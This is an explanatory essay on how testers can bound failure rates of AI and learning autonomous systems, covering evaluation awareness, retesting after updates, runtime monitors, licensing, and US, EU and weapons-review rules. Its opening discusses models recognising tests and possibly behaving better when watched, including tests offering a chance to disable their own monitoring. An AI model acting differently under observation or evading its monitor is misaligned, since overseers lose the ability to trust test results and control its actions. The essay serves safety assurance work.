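Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13 per cent of test conversations with an automated auditor, according to the system card Anthropic published with the model in September 2025. It may have recognised tests more often than that, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

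Let r be the share of tests that a model recognises. Let f be its failure rate when it does not recognise a test, and g its rate when it does. Testers then observe a failure rate of

(1 − r) × f + r × g

If the model never fails a test that it recognises, g is zero and the true rate in use is the observed rate divided by 1 − r. Suppose the model passes 3,000 tests without a failure. The limit this supports, at 95 per cent confidence, weakens as the model recognises more of them:

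| Share of tests recognised | Tests that still count | Limit on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 13% | 2,610 | 1 in 870 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 100% | 0 | None |

*Calculated with the 3/p rule, assuming that recognition is unrelated to how likely the model is to fail.*

Recognition in 13 per cent of tests would therefore do little damage if it were spread evenly, but it probably isn't, because the most dangerous scenarios tend to look the most artificial. Suppose 100 of the 3,000 tests give the model a chance to disable its own monitoring, and it recognises 95 of them as tests. That leaves only five useful tests of the most serious risk, and five clean results are consistent with a failure rate as high as 45 per cent. An average across all 3,000 tests would hide this problem.

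Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. A model may do something harmful because it treats the scenario as a game in which nobody can get hurt, in which case the test overstates the danger. Many models may behave the same way whether they recognise a test or not. Developers can check whether recognition affects the results by making a scenario more realistic, or by weakening the internal signals that appear when a model treats a scenario as a possible test, and then comparing the results. If failures become more common, the original result was too favourable. If nothing changes, this is some evidence that recognition doesn't matter in that scenario, provided that the change did make the model less likely to treat it as a test.

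Testers can also build scenarios from records of real use, which give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. But they can't wait for real examples of a catastrophe, and a model may recognise an invented one as a test. For the most serious failures, testers have better grounds for confidence if a restriction works whether or not the model can detect a test. For example, a model without access to a power station's controls can't misuse them, even if it can detect every test.

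## How long does a test result hold while the system goes on learning?

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot wants to show that it fails less than once in every 100,000 times someone steps into its path. By the 3/p rule, this takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or 30 days in a simulator that runs 10,000 a day. But the robot updates itself every week. If each update makes the earlier results invalid, the count restarts after 70,000 trials, and no version ever completes enough trials.

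| Time between updates | Clean trials per version | Strongest claim before the next update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 1 week | 70,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 30 days | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 90 days | 900,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

If the trials take 30 days and the maker replaces each version after 30 days, a version qualifies just as its successor is due. Thirty simulators running in parallel could finish the trials in a day, which would give even a version replaced after a week six days of approved service, but adding test tracks costs more than adding simulators.

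The Department of Defense guidebook describes test results for a system that learns in operation as only a "snapshot" of its performance. But not every update invalidates all earlier results. If the robot has only stored the position of one more gate, most of last week's test results probably still hold. Testers need a justified way to determine how many of the results still hold, or a way to slow or restrict the learning.

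### Freezing the system between releases

The simplest response is to stop the robots learning while in service and update them in batches. When a retrained copy seems better, testers run the 300,000 trials on it, and the whole fleet switches over if it passes. With one simulator, the maker can release at most one version every 30 days. Lessons reach the fleet 30 to 60 days after the experience they come from, so if a new type of bollard confuses the robots, they'll go on hitting it for at least another month.

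Frequent releases also give bad versions more chances to pass the test. A version that only just misses the target has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the maker submits 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46 per cent.

Freezing the software also doesn't stop the street from changing, so the failure rate can still rise. Suppose a frozen robot fails once in 200,000 demands, well within the target. Electric scooters then become popular and account for one demand in 100, and the robot fails to stop for one scooter in 500. Its overall failure rate rises to about one in 40,000.

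The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires the armed services to monitor changes in both the operational environment and the weapon's design, and to identify when either makes more testing necessary.

### Retesting only what changed

Regression testing means repeating earlier tests after a change, to check that what used to work still does. For ordinary software, tools can record which tests execute which parts of the code. If only 4,000 of the maker's 50,000 tests use the robot's stored map, the maker can change the map code alone and repeat just those 4,000, which takes about ten hours.

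This saving depends on knowing that a change in one part can't affect the others. Programmers can often trace the connections in code, but a single parameter in a neural network may influence a great many outputs, so after retraining the tool would select every test that uses the camera.

Testers can look for changes in behaviour instead. They play recorded sensor data to the old and new versions and list the demands on which the two choose different actions. If the versions disagree on 1,000 of a million recorded demands, the testers can concentrate on those 1,000. The comparison takes little work because people have to judge which action was right only when the versions disagree.

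On their own, 4,000 regression tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about one in 1,300. They catch common breakages but don't re-establish a claim of one in 100,000. They also cover only situations developers had already thought of, so they can miss bad behavior the system has newly learned.

*A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, IDA, 2016) points out that when a system's requirements change partway through development, engineers have to make the change work and then rebuild the argument that the system is dependable. Tate and colleagues wanted a strong theory of how separate pieces of evidence combine, so that testers would know which pieces to replace and which to keep.

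### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Comparing versions can supply part of that theory. A new version can fail on a demand only if the old one would have failed too, or if the two behave differently. Its failure rate therefore has a limit:

p_new ≤ p_old + d × h

Here d is the share of demands on which the versions behave differently, and h is the new version's failure rate on those demands.

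Suppose one version has run 600,000 trials without a failure, enough for an upper limit of one failure in 200,000 demands. A week of learning then changes the robot's behaviour in one demand in 1,000. To keep the total failure rate below one in 100,000, the testers must show that h, the failure rate on the changed demands, is below one in 200. This takes 600 trials without a failure, chosen at random from the changed demands, plus many quick comparisons of the two versions to measure d, the share of demands that changed. The simulator can run the 600 trials in an hour and a half. The conclusion is a little less certain than before, because each of the two limits has up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, giving a combined chance of up to 10 per cent.

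The testers should compare each new version with the one that had 600,000 trials, not with last week's. Otherwise the allowances add up, and the second update would exceed the margin. If the robot behaves differently from the original in one demand in 50 after a year, h has to be below one in 4,000. Showing this takes 12,000 clean trials, or just over a day.

The method needs recorded demands that resemble future ones, and a usable definition of "differently". Retraining usually shifts every steering angle by a tiny amount. If every shift counts as a difference, the two versions differ on every demand and the method saves no testing. Testers can ignore shifts of less than a degree only if they can show that such shifts never matter. The method therefore suits yes/no decisions, such as whether to brake, better than steering. It can also miss a change in memory, since two versions may respond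 identically to the recorded demands but store different notes that lead them to act differently later.

Another approach counts each old trial as a fraction of a new one. Suppose 70,000 clean trials follow each weekly update, and each update multiplies the weight of all earlier trials by w. The total evidence then settles at

70,000 ÷ (1 − w)

Reaching 300,000 requires a w of about 0.77. An assessor who chooses 0.5 gets 140,000 and never approves the robot, while one who chooses 0.9 gets 700,000, more than twice what the claim needs. The trials can't show which assessor is right. The calculation also treats every update as equally damaging, though most may be harmless and one disastrous.

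Bev Littlewood and three colleagues showed in 2020 that the old version's record can mislead an assessor even when the new version is certainly no worse. Suppose an assessor thinks the old version is equally likely to be good, failing once in a million demands, or bad, failing once in 10,000. A bad version would almost certainly fail during 70,000 demands, so a run without failures would make the assessor 99.9 per cent sure that the old version is good.

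Now suppose the update leaves a good version alone but improves a bad one, so that the bad one fails once in 50,000 trials. This still misses the target of one in 100,000, but the fault is now harder to detect, because the improved version has a 25 per cent chance of getting through 70,000 trials without a failure. After a clean run, the assessor should be only 79 per cent sure that the robot meets the target. Someone who reused the old starting beliefs because "the new one can only be better" would still claim to be 99.9 per cent sure.

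### Agreeing on the changes in advance

Testers can also approve a range of changes in advance. Suppose the robot may learn only how fast to travel, up to 1.5 metres a second, and how close to keep to walls, down to half a metre. The testers run their 300,000 trials at the fastest speed and the closest distance. If the robot always gets safer as it slows down or moves away from walls, the result covers every setting it could learn, however often it updates.

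That condition may not hold. A slower robot spends longer crossing each driveway, so a slow setting may be the most dangerous. The testers would have to check several settings or find a reason why danger rises steadily with speed.

Limits on a neural network's parameters are much less useful than limits on behaviour. If an artificial neuron adds up 1,000 inputs that each equal 1, moving every weight by 0.01 can change the total by 10. The robot's behaviour can therefore change completely even if no parameter moves far.

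If the maker can't confine learning to safe settings, a limit on its pace at least gives the test result an expiry date. Let p0 be the failure rate that the tests have ruled out exceeding, L the highest rate the requirement allows, and g the most that learning can add in a week. The result holds for

(L − p0) ÷ g weeks

If p0 is one in 200,000, L is one in 100,000 and g is one in 2 million, the result holds for ten weeks. But the 600,000 trials that establish p0 take 60 days, and the robot keeps learning while the testers work on a frozen copy. When they finish, the result holds for only ten more days, and the next one is 60 days away. Six simulators would finish the trials in ten days and leave 60 days of use.

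Finding g is hard because the formula requires the largest possible change from an update, and a record of past updates gives only a typical one. The size of a change has no obvious limit if the agent can pick up a dangerous habit from a single stored note.

### A monitor with a simple fallback

A runtime monitor can make some results independent of what the robot learns. The learned software drives, and the monitor, a separate program, switches control to a simple, verified controller when the robot reaches a limit. Engineers often call this a Simplex architecture, after a design that Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. If the monitor and the fallback controller are proven to prevent a collision whatever the learned software does, the proof still holds after every update to that software.

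To prove this, the maker first has to show that the monitor detects every dangerous state, allowing for sensor errors. A monitor that relies on the robot's own pedestrian detector will miss any pedestrian the detector misses. A separate laser scanner that reacts to any solid object is easier to verify because it doesn't have to classify the object.

The maker also has to prove that the handover is early enough. The robot travels at 1.5 metres a second and needs 0.56 metres to brake. If up to 0.3 seconds pass between a person coming too close and the brakes engaging, the robot travels up to another 0.45 metres. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second covers up to 1.58 metres before the robot stops. The monitor must therefore act when the person is about 2.6 metres away, plus an allowance for sensor error.

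It can't do this for someone who steps out of a doorway one metre ahead. At 0.5 metres a second, the required distance drops to about one metre, so the monitor would also have to enforce a much lower speed near doorways.

The fallback has to work from every state in which it might take over. Stopping is usually safe on a pavement, but not on a level crossing, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The learned software must also be unable to alter or disable the monitor or the fallback.

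A monitor needs its own tests, as Tate and colleagues illustrate with a bug in the Boeing 787. Developers took a check on whether data packets from the aircraft's transponder were correctly aligned and built it into the software that handled misaligned packets. They set no standard for how well the new routine should perform and did not monitor it in testing, so they didn't know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover.

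A good monitor reduces the testing needed even if the maker can't prove that it catches everything. Suppose the learned software creates a dangerous situation in at most one demand in 1,000, and the monitor and fallback fail in at most one such situation in 100. The robot then fails at most once in 100,000 demands. Testers can support the two limits separately with 3,000 and 300 clean trials, instead of the 300,000 needed to test the whole robot directly, although the two chances of error again add up.

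Learning may make dangerous situations more common, but the maker will see this in the monitor's log. If the fleet meets 10,000 demands a day, the log should contain about ten interventions each day, and a rise to 20 would be obvious within a week. Without the log, the maker would have to notice that failures came every five days instead of every ten, which could take months.

The rescue rate is harder to keep up to date, because later versions may get into worse situations than the ones tested. If interventions don't reduce the robot's reward, it could even learn to rely on the monitor for routine braking and approach people faster.

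The Department of Defense guidebook recommends such monitors but says that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions and checking it in real time is a significant challenge. Some failures also have no boundary that a monitor could measure soon enough to prevent them. Tate and colleagues note that it is much easier to recognise afterwards that a vehicle is stuck than to choose a good path through rough ground. Testers can score a mistake after it happens, but a monitor would have to detect it earlier to prevent a collision.

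### Licences that widen with experience

Tate and colleagues proposed licensing autonomous systems rather like drivers. An authority would approve a system for particular missions in particular conditions, then widen the licence as evidence accumulated.

Their example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights. Strong winds push it off course and spoil its estimates of its speed, so it may hit trees, buildings or utility poles. Its first licence would cover light winds over flat ground. Later licences would add either stronger winds or obstructed terrain, but not both, and only the last would permit general operations. The military could field the drone as soon as it was useful under a narrow licence, and use those flights to collect evidence for a wider one.

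For a system that learns, the authority would have to renew the licence. Testers would run regression tests at intervals, or recall a machine when a monitor detected its decisions moving away from a standard of good behaviour. The renewed licence might be wider or narrower. If it was narrower, the operators might be able to reset the machine to the state it was in when they first fielded it. A reset discards everything the machine has learned since, including anything useful, and the old test results become valid again only if the surroundings haven't changed much.

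Experience in easy conditions also provides little evidence about hard ones. A drone could make thousands of flights on calm days without meeting the gusts between tall buildings. Separate licences for flying in wind and flying near obstacles don't justify doing both at once, because the danger here comes from the combination.

A driving test lasts less than an hour, which is too short to support a claim of one failure in 100,000. Examiners can accept this limited evidence because each candidate resembles millions of earlier drivers, who generally became safer with practice. A new type of learning robot has no comparable record, so its examiner lacks that reason to expect it to improve with experience.

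Tate and colleagues acknowledged that the testing methods of 2016 were not sufficient for fielding autonomous systems that could learn. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook recommends task-based certification, in which testers certify a machine only for the tasks it has mastered. The guidebook warns that realistic scenarios are hard to develop and that judging a complex task can be subjective.

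### The rules on retesting in 2026

Directive 3000.09 requires new tests whenever an autonomous weapon changes after its initial operational testing. The tests must show that the change has not degraded critical safety features, and identify any new operating states. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order extra tests for each new or revised state. If the way the weapon moves between states has changed, the whole system may need testing again.

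The Department of Defense's 2023 text requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside the scope of the original review. Some weapons are exempt, including certain defensive systems that work under an operator's supervision.

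These rules are easiest to apply when an engineer makes a change on a known date. When a weapon learns a little from each mission, someone has to decide when its behaviour amounts to a "revised" state or a substantially different algorithm.

The directive is being revised. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews afterwards. In a June letter, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the deadline left enough time to analyse how the changes might increase the risks to American troops. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

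American medical regulation does more to accommodate planned change. Since December 2022, a federal statute has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The maker describes the changes it plans, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks they may bring. It can then make those changes without a new application, as the maker of Fibresolve did when it retrained its software. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 allows for automatic updates and for devices that adapt differently at different hospitals. But it recommends that the planned changes be specific and that the maker be able to verify them, which rules out an open-ended plan to keep improving the device.

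The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. A provider must have such a system assessed again after a "substantial modification". Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded them in the technical documentation. The Act also requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later learning. It does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

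Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply from August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

The American and European provisions both favour learning that the maker can describe beforehand. A robot could adjust its speed within an approved range, but if it learned an unforeseen way past roadworks, the maker would probably need a new assessment. Neither provision specifies how many trials are needed, so the maker has to propose how much testing each planned change needs and convince the assessor.

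### Reviewing a weapon that learns

International law also bears on the order of testing and use for weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but has long reviewed its weapons in a similar way.

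If a weapon learns in operation, a complete review before deployment would have to cover everything it might learn. The legal scholar Tim McFarland and the engineer Zena Assaad argued in 2023 that such a review may be infeasible for all but the most tightly constrained weapons. Many commentators therefore want reviewers to examine the weapon's initial behaviour before deployment and periodically examine what it has learned since.

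McFarland and Assaad saw a legal problem with this proposal. Article 36 is supposed to prevent unlawful use, but under periodic review a weapon might fight for weeks in a way that no reviewer had considered. They concluded that later reviews are lawful only if each one covers both the weapon's present behaviour and whatever it might reasonably learn before the next review. If the reviewers are sufficiently certain that the weapon's behaviour won't go beyond what they covered, the series of reviews as a whole satisfies Article 36.

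How much a weapon may learn between reviews depends on the legal risk. A weapon that locates and shoots targets may learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving target without a new review, because this serves the same goal more efficiently. But if it learns to attack targets closer to civilians than the original reviewers expected, it needs a new review, even if the change helps it destroy more targets.

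This is a sensible way to divide the cases, but reviewers still need tests, because they can't tell from the weapon's goal alone whether an improvement has raised the risk to civilians. Aiming further ahead, for example, also changes where missed shots land, and a civilian may be there. Reviewers also need a limit on how fast the weapon can learn, for the same reason that an expiry date needs a value for g. McFarland and Assaad accept that developers will probably have to constrain the learning to make such reviews possible.

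They also doubt that reviewers could always reach a weapon in combat, or that enough experts would be available in the field. If each weapon learns separately, each needs its own review. At one day per review, a force of 500 drones needs 500 days of expert time in every cycle. Freezing the drones during missions and giving them all the same reviewed update would cut this to a single review, but it would also stop them from adapting during a battle, and that adaptation is the main military reason for letting them learn in operation.

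### Testing on the public

Most of these arrangements collect some of their evidence after release, and critics object that this makes the public part of the experiment. Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians who meet a delivery robot usually have not consented and cannot withdraw, and they may get nothing from the service.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The company relied on a human operator to step in, but the operator was looking away from the road.

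Supporters of testing in service reply that makers can release a system in stages. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 deliveries a day, and a new version has a fault that injures someone once in 10,000 deliveries. The maker needs three days to trace an injury to the fault and withdraw the version. If the whole fleet runs the new version, about 30 people are injured in that time. If only 1 per cent of the fleet runs it, the first injury happens after about ten days, and the maker will probably withdraw the version before there is a second.

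Staging mainly limits the harm that occurs between the first failure and the response. It doesn't prevent the first injury, and it usually misses rare faults. A fault that injures someone once in a million deliveries has only a 3 per cent chance of appearing during a month on 1 per cent of the fleet. The maker would then probably release the version to the whole fleet, where the fault would injure someone about every ten days.

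The reply is therefore stronger when the maker has good evidence before the first stage. After 30,000 clean trials on a track that resembles the street, the maker can claim a limit of one injury in 10,000 deliveries. The expected number of injuries in a first stage of 1,000 deliveries would then be at most 0.1. A regulator could require such a calculation, tell residents about the trial and make the maker pay for any injuries. These measures limit the risk that the maker can impose on people, but they don't amount to consent.

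Staged release also assumes that the rest of the fleet will receive the version that passed the first stage. If the robots go on learning separately during the trial, no single version produced the clean record.
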